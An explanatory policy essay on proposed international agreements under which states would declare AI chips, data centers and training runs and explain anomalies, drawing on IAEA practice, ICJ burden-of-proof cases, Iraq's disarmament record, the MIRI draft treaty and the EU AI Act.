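# Declaring AI compute and explaining anomalies under international agreements

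## AI compute, and why states would declare it

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialized chips, most of which are housed by the thousand in data centers, and only a few companies and governments can afford enough of it for the largest AI models. Because chips are physical objects, several research groups have proposed international AI compute agreements, under which states would limit or monitor AI development through the chips it needs. Each state would formally declare its chips, data centers and large training runs, and would have to explain any mismatch between its declarations and other evidence.

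No AI compute agreement is in force. Every AI provision described below is a proposal, and the practical experience comes from other fields: nuclear material, chemical weapons, strategic arms and exported chips.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up nearly all the arithmetic in a modern AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and its H100, released in 2022, has become the usual standard for comparison. A data center supplies power, cooling, and the fast network that lets thousands of chips work on one problem. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking.

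Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers run huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and update the parameters after each batch. A large training run uses thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question, and it spreads easily over many sites because each request is small. The same chips can do both, so counting a state's chips does not show how it uses them. Newer methods make the two harder to separate, because developers have models generate masses of trial answers, which is inference, and then train on the answers that score well.

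A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the seconds they run, and the fraction of peak speed they reach. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, and at 40 percent of peak speed the run would total about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

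States own chips of many makes and generations, so adding them up requires a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit is rough. For example, a conversion based only on arithmetic speed would count Nvidia's H200 the same as the H100, because both perform the same number of operations per second, but the H200 has about three-quarters more memory and is better at running large models. An agreement would have to fix the formula in advance, or each party would choose the one that made its holdings look smaller.

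### Why chips are the thing to count

Algorithms and data matter as much to an AI model as compute does, but they are very hard to count. Researchers can carry an algorithm across a border in their heads, and anyone with access to a data set can copy it. Chips are easier to count because each is a physical object in one place, and few companies can make advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the world's leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies, so there are production and sales records that the buying state does not control. Large clusters also need substations and cooling plant, which satellites can photograph. A state's stock of chips also limits how much training it can do, because the chips can perform only so many FLOP in the time available.

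Counting chips has several weaknesses. Chips are small enough to smuggle, and their location doesn't reliably show who uses them, because a company can rent capacity on another continent. On November 16, 2026, the US government announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through overseas data centers, a route that export rules aimed at direct sales may leave open, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Western suppliers' records will also become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under license, because it was building its own "chip stack", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,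 Bessent says* (2026). He put China "probably many years behind", but he was defending American export controls at the time, which gave him a reason to think so. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same FLOP, so a fixed limit on compute will restrict capability less as they improve.

### Why a state would declare, and what a declaration must be

Governments are reluctant to show a rival a list of their strategic assets, and the main reason to do it is to get the rival's list in return. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and guardrails will "understandably assume the worst" and believe that it is racing without regard for safety. He is writing about safety practices, but the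 same reasoning seems to apply to chips, since a government that suspects a rival of a hidden training run has a motive to start its own. A declaration also commits the state that makes it, because a false number is itself a breach and the state takes on part of the burden of proof.

A useful declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it includes everything the state had to declare. If a state lists 50,000 chips at one site and has exactly 50,000 there, its declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state keeps another 20,000 in an unlisted building. Inspectors can test correctness by counting the chips at the listed site, but to check completeness they need information from outside the declaration, such as export records, electricity use, satellite images or an insider's account. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International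 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, uncovered a large weapons program that Iraq had left out of its declarations.

The completeness of a declaration also depends on what a government knows about its own territory. Private companies own most AI chips, and a state cannot declare chips that companies have not reported to it. China already requires developers to register and test models, as Sheehan describes, but this does not give the government an inventory of chips.

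### From declaration to response

Suppose a state declares 200,000 H100-equivalents at four sites. A verification body, which could be an international organization or the other treaty partner, checks the figures against other evidence. It notices a new substation feeding a large building that is not on any list. This is an anomaly, meaning a mismatch between a declaration and other evidence, or within the declaration itself.

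The verification body then sends a clarification request, a formal question that the state must answer, usually by a deadline. The state replies that the building holds a cryptocurrency mine and supplies purchase records for the equipment. Many anomalies will have similarly ordinary explanations. Chips may have been in transit on the day of the count, or the owner and the landlord may each have reported the same racks.

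If the records do not settle the question, inspectors *visit* the building, ideally under arrangements that let them check for AI accelerators without exposing unrelated secrets. Somebody must then *judge* whether the explanation is good enough, whether compliance remains unconfirmed, or whether the evidence shows that the state has broken its obligations. The other parties can *respond* with anything from more frequent inspections to penalties, and they should treat unconfirmed compliance differently from a proven violation.

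### The main proposals

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a model treaty (the MIRI draft). Under it, states would place AI chips in declared, monitored facilities and keep training runs below set sizes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. Of the three, only the MIRI draft has treaty language for a duty to declare. The other two deal mostly with whether the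 checking could be done, and Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology does not exist yet or lacks serious testing.

### The US–China talks of 2026

An AI compute agreement would have little effect without the United States and China, which build the most advanced systems. The two governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, but nothing they have announced would require either to declare its compute.

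At their Beijing summit in May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The talks planned for September were to be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On September 20, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls.

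Trump and Xi took up the idea at their Washington summit later that week. The White House described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

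Two months later those questions remained open. Bessent said on November 10 that the sides had agreed to establish a direct channel and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same newspaper's account of the Shenzhen meeting is more cautious, reporting that the sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported just before that meeting that the mechanism was not yet operational and that contact had relied largely on senior officials speaking directly.

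Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The clearest outcome on AI was an agreement on its military use. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to the Chinese account, carried by Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese readout did not address chip controls, and The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, reported no major breakthrough. Neither government has explained how the military understanding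 would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

An incident channel would cover events rather than compute holdings, and would carry only what the sender chose to report. No announced term lets the receiving side demand an answer or send inspectors. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

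British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 summit of November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The four safeguards he listed include human control, incident reporting and independent assessment, but not declaring compute. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November that does cover chips. VOA reported that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. This is meant to keep chips from others, but it does not commit the signatories to account for their own.

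### Who objects, and why

The most important opponent is the US government. Trump told the APEC summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (A News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Washington had already planned to press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent argues that this lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberattacks. On that view, a limit on compute would weaken the defense. Supporters of a limit reply that it would bind both sides, but this is reassuring only if each can check the other. The American objection to new international bodies would not rule out a bilateral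 treaty under which the United States and China checked each other.

China speaks more favorably of coordination, but an inventory of chips would probably be awkward for it too. A complete list would show the United States how well US export controls were working and which restricted chips China had obtained despite them.

Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are "probably not possible right now" between rivals who each see AI as critical to supremacy. He would instead have each country improve safety for its own reasons while sharing selected threat information and testing methods. He also warns against letting China trade safety measures for looser chip controls. That condition is hard to reconcile with a compute agreement, since any bargain over how many chips each side may hold would directly affect those controls. He treats binding agreements as a bonus for now, but concedes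 that, depending on where the technology goes, his more modest approach "might well prove insufficient".

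## How declaring and explaining shift the burden of proof

The burden of proof decides who loses when neither side in a dispute can show what happened. If an AI compute agreement left the burden on the accuser, a state suspected of a secret training run would win whenever the evidence was inconclusive, so it would have a reason to keep it that way. Duties to declare chips and explain anomalies shift some of the risk of losing onto the suspected state, and how much they shift depends on their wording. The UN Security Council applied a very strong version of this approach to Iraq from 1991 to 2003, which partly succeeded but also gave serious reason for caution.

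### Proving, answering and the strength of evidence

The burden of proof normally stays with one side throughout a dispute, while the burden of producing evidence can pass back and forth. In the case of the unlisted building with the new substation, the verification body must first produce something, such as a satellite photograph, that makes a hidden data center plausible. The state must then respond, for example with purchase records for cryptocurrency machines. If inspectors find that the serial numbers on those records belong to machines at another site, the state must give a better answer. If its second explanation is possible but weak, and nobody can find out more, an accuser that carries the burden of proof may still lose.

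The standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before the judge accepts a fact, determines how much reversing the burden matters. If the test is only whether a hidden run is more likely than not, reversing the burden changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the standard is 95 percent certainty, an accuser who bears the burden wins only if the probability of a hidden run is above 95 percent. If the state must instead prove its innocence to the same standard, it loses unless that probability is below 5 percent. Reversing the burden therefore changes the result in every case between 5 and 95 percent. Negotiators who argue about the burden without settling the standard would leave most of the question open.

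### What international courts ask of the claimant

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, normally requires the party that asserts a fact to prove it. When Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on the river that forms their border, it argued that the two countries' 1975 treaty on the river called for a precautionary approach, and that this reversed the burden of proof or at least divided it equally. The ICJ rejected this argument in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). It said that precaution might help to interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden, and that nothing in the treaty's text divided it equally. The Court did expect Uruguay to co-operate by providing evidence in its possession. Drafters of an AI agreement who want to reverse the burden should therefore say so in the text. A court would probably not infer a reversal from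 the dangers of AI alone.

The Court was more flexible later that year in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (ICJ, 2010), a case about a man held in state custody. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (then Zaire) arrested Diallo, a Guinean businessman, in November 1995 and expelled him in January 1996. Guinea claimed that he was detained continuously for 66 days, while the Congo maintained that it released him after two days and rearrested him in January. The file contained a committal note dated November 5 and a release document dated January 10, but the Congo could produce no evidence of a release in between. The Court accepted Guinea's 66 days. It held that a claimant generally need not prove that an authority failed to follow a procedure, because the authority can usually produce documents showing that it followed it.

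Guinea still had to support its other claims. The Court rejected its allegation of death threats and its claim that a second detention began on January 14 because Guinea offered no evidence for either. A missing document also does not always count against the state. According to the ICJ, this depends on whether the obligation normally produces written records and on how much time has passed. In its 2012 compensation judgment in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo*, the Court again applied the general rule flexibly because the respondent may be better placed to establish certain facts.

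An older case is closer to that of a hidden data center, since it concerned secret activity on a state's own territory. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not show who had laid them. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the ICJ held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because this control made direct proof so hard to get, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, and Britain won on that basis.

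The standard of proof is less predictable. According to *Annexe 4* (2015), a litigation paper on the website of the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the Court's Statute and Rules do not set one, and the parties learn which standard the judges applied only from the judgment. The paper counts at least five standards in the Court's practice, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It comes from an interested party and the exact count is open to argument, but a state that accused another of secret AI training could not be sure in advance how much evidence it would need.

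### Declaring: proving an omission instead of a secret run

A declaration helps the accuser by giving it something easier to prove. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s working at 40 percent of peak speed would reach that total in about 29 days. Afterwards the main direct evidence would be computer logs and a file containing the model's parameters, and the operator could delete the logs and move the file in an afternoon. The building, its power supply and probably its chips would remain. Once a state has signed a list of all its AI data centers, the accuser needs to show only that a facility that belonged on the list is missing from it, without reconstructing what the chips computed in a particular month.

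Nuclear inspectors already work this way. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document that forms the basis for inspection agreements with states without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), covers "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. During the negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspections to the material a state had reported. The drafters rejected this because a state could then have escaped inspection by leaving material out. In July 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that rules on compliance, condemned Iraq for failing to declare nuclear material. In 1992 it took up the case of Romania, whose former regime had reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it. This still counted as noncompliance, but the new government had reported the matter itself, and the Board sent it to the Security Council "for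 information purposes".

Proving that a state left compute out of its declaration does not establish why it did so. A government that relies on companies' reports may have signed an incomplete list in good faith. The agreement would still hold the state responsible, because declarations would otherwise be meaningless, but the other parties would have learned much more about the government's record-keeping than about its intentions.

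### Answering: silence as a breach

If a state has no duty to answer an awkward question, its safest response is often to say nothing, which leaves the accuser with its original suspicion and no new evidence. A treaty can change this by making the failure to reply a violation, even if the suspicion is wrong.

Pulp Mills shows the difference, because Argentina could prove that Uruguay had not sent required information but not that Uruguay's mill had done any harm. The 1975 treaty required Uruguay to tell a joint river commission about planned works, so that the commission could decide within 30 days whether they might cause significant damage. Uruguay authorized the mills without sending the information, although the commission asked several times. The ICJ found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, and by eleven to three that it had not breached its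 obligations to protect the river.

An AI agreement could use the same separation. If the state with the unlisted building missed the deadline for answering a clarification request, it would be in breach, and the verification body would not have to show that the building held a single chip. But the breach must have consequences. The Court decided that its finding of breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina and declined to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, which went on operating. A government hiding a large training run would readily accept a reprimand for not replying. The agreement also needs a rule on replies that arrive on time but contain no information, or a state could meet its duty to answer just by sending a letter.

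### Acting on the inability to verify

INFCIRC/153 goes further, in two paragraphs that the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints in full. Paragraph 18 lets the Board decide that an action by a state, which could include opening a site, is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board can then call on the state to act without delay, even if the state has started a formal dispute over the demand.

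Under paragraph 19, the Board may act if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to find that diversion took place. It may report the matter to the Security Council, among other measures. The state therefore bears the risk if the facts stay unclear.

Paragraph 19 gives the state some protection by requiring the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided and to allow the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply reassurance. However, a state that disagrees with the finding cannot take it to arbitration, because paragraph 22 excludes paragraph 19 findings from the tribunals that settle other disputes under the agreement. The Board is a political body, and the state cannot appeal its decision to an independent judge.

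The Board used both provisions against North Korea in 1993. Inspectors had found inconsistencies between North Korea's declaration and their own results, and in February the Board decided that access to further information and two undeclared sites was "essential and urgent". North Korea did not provide it. On April 1 the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion, and it referred the case to the Security Council. Inspectors hoped that waste at the two sites would show whether North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but they did not claim to know that the sites held hidden plutonium.

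Paragraph 19 applies regardless of whose fault it is that verification failed. This is a fairly small problem for nuclear material, which inspectors have decades of experience measuring, but it could be a large one for AI. Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology for checking what chips are doing is immature, so a verification body might be unable to confirm compliance because its own instruments did not work. An AI version of the rule would be fairer if it applied only where the state had withheld access or records it was obliged to provide.

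### Presumptions in two AI texts

A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as established once someone has proved another. It is useful when the first fact is hard to prove and the second is fairly easy. INFCIRC/153 handles purpose in a similar way. Its stated objective is to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find that material is missing do not need to discover what the state wanted it for.

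*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), applies a presumption to the aim of AI development. Under Article II(2)(a), the parties are to assume that development aimed at creating artificial superintelligence if it violated the limits in Article IV and the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's technical organization, had not explicitly authorized it. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The accuser still has to prove that the run took place and how large it was. The presumption only prevents the accused state from arguing that its aim was harmless.

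The provision contains no way to rebut the assumption. It would apply to a hospital network that trained an unauthorized medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the model's purpose were clear. The draft tries to handle such cases beforehand by allowing the Coalition Technical Body to approve exceptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A state with a good reason therefore has to give it before the run. It is less clear whether the assumption would apply to smaller runs. States must report any run above 10^22 FLOP and obtain approval before it starts, so a secret run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would break that duty while staying far below the prohibited size. The drafters should settle whether such a run violates "the limits described in Article IV", because a state that violates them is assumed to have been trying to build a weapon against everyone.

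The European Union's AI Act already applies a rebuttable presumption to companies. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which place it in the category of systemic risk, according to the *Article 51* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, it may add "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the category, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines confirm that companies may contest the classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations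 for general purpose AI models* (2025).

This reverses the burden of proof, because the provider loses if the risk remains uncertain. It is also easier to accept than the MIRI version, because a provider that fails to rebut the presumption takes on extra duties, such as testing its model and reporting serious incidents, without being accused of wrongdoing. Wrongly including a safe model costs money, but that is more tolerable than missing a dangerous one.

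The Commission gained enforcement powers over these providers on August 2, 2026, including the power to require answers from them. Under Article 91 it can request documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance, and each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A provider that ignores a request, or replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the information proves insufficient, the Commission can examine the model itself. A compute agreement would need something close to this combination of a declared threshold, a duty to answer and a fine for not answering properly. The EU can impose these rules because the companies want to sell in Europe, but no comparable authority exists over the United States and China.

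### Iraq, 1991–2003

Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometers. Iraq had to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of these weapons. The Council would lift the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, once it agreed that Iraq had done everything required. Any permanent member could block that agreement, so the ban continued as long as doubts remained about Iraq's compliance.

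The arrangement exposed a secret Iraqi biological weapons program. Iraq denied ever having had one, but inspectors established from suppliers' records that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. About 17 tonnes remained unaccounted for. Iraq failed to find a believable explanation, and in July 1995 it admitted to having produced biological agents. Inspectors got this admission without finding any weapons, by identifying a gap in the accounts and insisting that Iraq explain it, which is how the duty to explain should work.

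The later gaps arose instead because Iraq had secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared in the summer of 1991, without the supervision that the resolution required and with few reliable records. When it admitted this, it could not show how much it had destroyed. In January 2003 Hans Blix, then head of the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document implied Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. The missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said that it had destroyed its anthrax, but offered no convincing evidence.

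By then Resolution 1441, of November 2002, had given Iraq a final opportunity and thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". False statements or omissions, together with a failure to co-operate fully, would be a further "material breach". Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages, much of it recycled from earlier declarations. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, argued that the resolution put the burden on Iraq to disarm and did not oblige inspectors to find what it had hidden. This was largely right as a reading of the text. But American and British leaders also presented the unexplained quantities as evidence that the weapons existed, which did not follow. Blix had warned in February, when discussing the missing agent, that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist".

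The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and that it had found no credible signs that Iraq had resumed production. It judged that the nuclear program had also ended in 1991. American troops found thousands of chemical munitions over the following years, but these were left over from before the Gulf War. Iraqi scientists also told the group that staff had poured anthrax into the ground near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and were afraid to tell anyone. Saddam also had some interest in leaving Iran unsure what weapons he had.

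The finding that Iraq had failed to account for its weapons was correct, but the belief that it still had them was wrong. A verification body would repeat this mistake if it treated a failure to account for AI compute as proof that a state still has it. An AI compute agreement therefore needs separate names and consequences for the two findings.

### Can a state prove a negative?

Iraq is also the best example for critics of any rule that makes a state prove its own compliance, because by 2003 it was largely telling the truth about its stockpiles but could not prove it. A government that shows inspectors a data center still cannot prove that there are no others in the country, so anyone who wants to keep sanctions in place can always ask about another building.

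As IAEA director in the 1990s, Hans Blix acknowledged that no inspection system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities. But a hidden program needs equipment, people and electricity, so a capable search that finds no trace of them makes its existence less likely. In March 2003, Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. The evidence could not completely rule one out, but his conclusion was correct.

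South Africa did much better than Iraq. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991, and disclosed them in 1993. It opened its sites and production records to inspectors, who concluded that the uranium its enrichment plant could have made was consistent with the stock it had declared. They could not rule out every possibility, but the other parties accepted the result.

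A better reply to the critics is that the duty should cover only things the state is able to document. A state can be asked what happened to 3,000 chips with known serial numbers that a supplier shipped to a company in its territory, without having to prove that it has no secret data center. A failed explanation is also stronger evidence of cheating when states have had to keep records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of the states that receive a clarification request are hiding something, and that 90 percent of these fail to explain the anomaly. If honest states have kept poor records and 30 percent of them also fail, only about 14 percent of all failures come from states that are hiding something. If the agreement has required everyone to keep records and only 2 percent of honest states fail, the share is about 70 percent. This difference shows why the ICJ asked in Diallo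 whether an obligation normally produces written documents before it held their absence against the Congo.

States would find it harder to explain what happened to chips that changed hands before an agreement existed. Companies have resold, scrapped and lost accelerators for years without any duty to record it, and some buyers who evaded export controls have good reason to keep no records. A government trying to account for these chips in its first declaration would be in something like Iraq's position after 1991, when it could not fully document the weapons it had destroyed. An agreement could let each state declare its known gaps at the start without penalty, and enforce the full duty to explain only for chips it acquires or disposes of afterwards. A state could hide chips by including them in its declared gaps, so the other parties would have to decide before signing how large a gap they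 could tolerate.

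## What has to be declared: chips, data centers and training runs

An agreement has to specify what states must declare before anyone can accuse a state of leaving something out. Suppose a state's declaration doesn't list a building that has a new substation. If the agreement requires states to declare only training runs, the building alone doesn't prove an omission. If it covers chips, the accuser has to show that there are enough of them inside. If it covers every data center with a power supply above, say, 10 megawatts, the accuser only has to show that the building is a data center of that size.

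Article V of the MIRI draft requires each state to register its larger clusters of AI chips, Article IV requires it to report larger training runs before they start, and Article VI places chip factories under monitoring. A data center appears on the register only because of the chips in it. Drafters could also require states to declare data center buildings regardless of the chips inside, much as the IAEA's expanded declaration covers buildings on nuclear sites that hold no nuclear material. Ten megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, would be a sensible initial threshold, because satellites reliably detect data centers above about that size, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The drawback is that operators of ordinary data centers would have to appear on a list of AI sites without owning any AI chips.

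### The 16-chip limit

The draft requires states to register covered chip clusters. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on one task. Companies usually buy H100s in servers of eight, so two servers don't have to be registered, but if a third is added in the same building, all 24 chips do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

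The limit of 16 makes sense only together with the limits on training. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, a less exact number format that some developers now train in. That is twice its 16-bit speed. Sixteen H100s running at half of peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the duty to report begins, and 100 times as long, or two years, to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Scher and colleagues accept that people could cross the lower threshold on unregistered chips, and rely on a two-year run being impractical.

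The draft also prohibits post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models and could only try to stop large modifications. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, which gives much weaker protection than the two-year figure. Memory limits make up for some of this, because the largest open models take up about a terabyte, nearly filling the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s before training starts.

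One objection is that 16 chips are far too few to worry about. The largest training runs known in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s at 16-bit precision and half of peak speed would need about 2,000 years to do that much computation. A critic who allows for a tenfold improvement in algorithms and wants such a run to take 50 years would set the limit at about 64 chips. The arithmetic is correct, but the draft bans runs of 10^24 FLOP, which are 500 times smaller, and 64 H100s at 8-bit precision could complete one in six months. The disagreement is therefore about whether 10^24 FLOP is the right threshold for the ban.

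MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers learn this only after training, when it may be too late, whereas they can estimate FLOP beforehand. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take, and the known relationship between FLOP and performance holds only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI expected one to two years to pass before any agreement took effect, during which the same FLOP would produce more capable models. It therefore set the limit below the FLOP used for some models that already existed, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24, and it admits that even this is a gamble. A government that thinks superintelligence is far off, or that current methods will not lead there, has little reason to accept so low a limit.

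The criticism that nobody could enforce the 16-chip limit is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The limit would still have some value, because an unregistered cluster would count as a breach if, for instance, a whistleblower revealed it. But a register of small clusters that other states could not check would do little to reassure them.

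### What the register contains, and how often it changes

Each state would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to submit its register, which would list every covered cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state would also have to move the clusters into declared facilities within the same 120 days, which might take longer than making the list because some data centers would need extra capacity. Scher and colleagues also considered doing this in stages, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could build up their capacity between stages, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

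The American experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, suggests that even 120 days could be too short. The convention gave each member 30 days to make its initial declarations. The United States did not declare its chemical industry until 2000, because Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998 and the Commerce Department then had to write regulations. An AI agreement would need domestic law in place before the declaration period began, or an honest state could begin in breach.

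Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures showing how incomplete the first register might be. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. A tolerance of 1 percent would leave about 200,000 chips unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100 and they all worked together, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half. Any tolerance for gaps in the first register should therefore be set as a number of chips, not a percentage.

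After that, each state would update its register at least every 90 days. A thousand H100s could finish a banned run well within that time, so a quarterly list would show where the chips are but give little evidence of how they were used between updates. States would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and get the Coalition Technical Body's approval. This would be a nuisance for large data centers, which constantly replace failed chips. Without a standing approval for repairs, the rule would lead to many harmless late notices that looked like anomalies.

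Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the technical body had certified their destruction, and states could not destroy any without oversight. This should prevent the problem Iraq had after 1991, when it could not account for weapons it had destroyed in secret.

Newly made chips should be easier to account for than old ones. Under Article VI, monitors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and testing to installation in a registered cluster, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A state's holdings on one date should then equal its previous holdings plus deliveries, minus transfers and certified destruction. Foreign suppliers could confirm deliveries of imported chips, but the other parties would need monitors inside the factories for chips made in China.

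### Reporting a training run

The draft requires much more information about training runs than about chips. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the state would have to provide all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Technical staff would get supervised access to the data but could not take copies away. One inspector representing the United States and one representing China, both physically present, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The run could use only methods on an approved list, to keep banned research out of new models.

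This is closer to licensing than to declaration, and it would apply to quite small projects. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars, which implies about $10,000 for a 10^22 run. University groups spend that much on single experiments. The technical body could grant a presumption of approval to safe uses such as medical technology, but if it did so sparingly, the two governments would need inspectors for a very large number of minor runs. Requiring only a notice for runs between 10^22 and 10^23, and approval above that, would provide the same information without most of the inspections, but it would do less to stop developers from using forbidden methods.

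### Who makes the declaration

The state signs the declaration, but Scher and colleagues expect governments to require reports from every owner of more than 16 H100s. They also expect governments to compare those reports with distributors' sales records.

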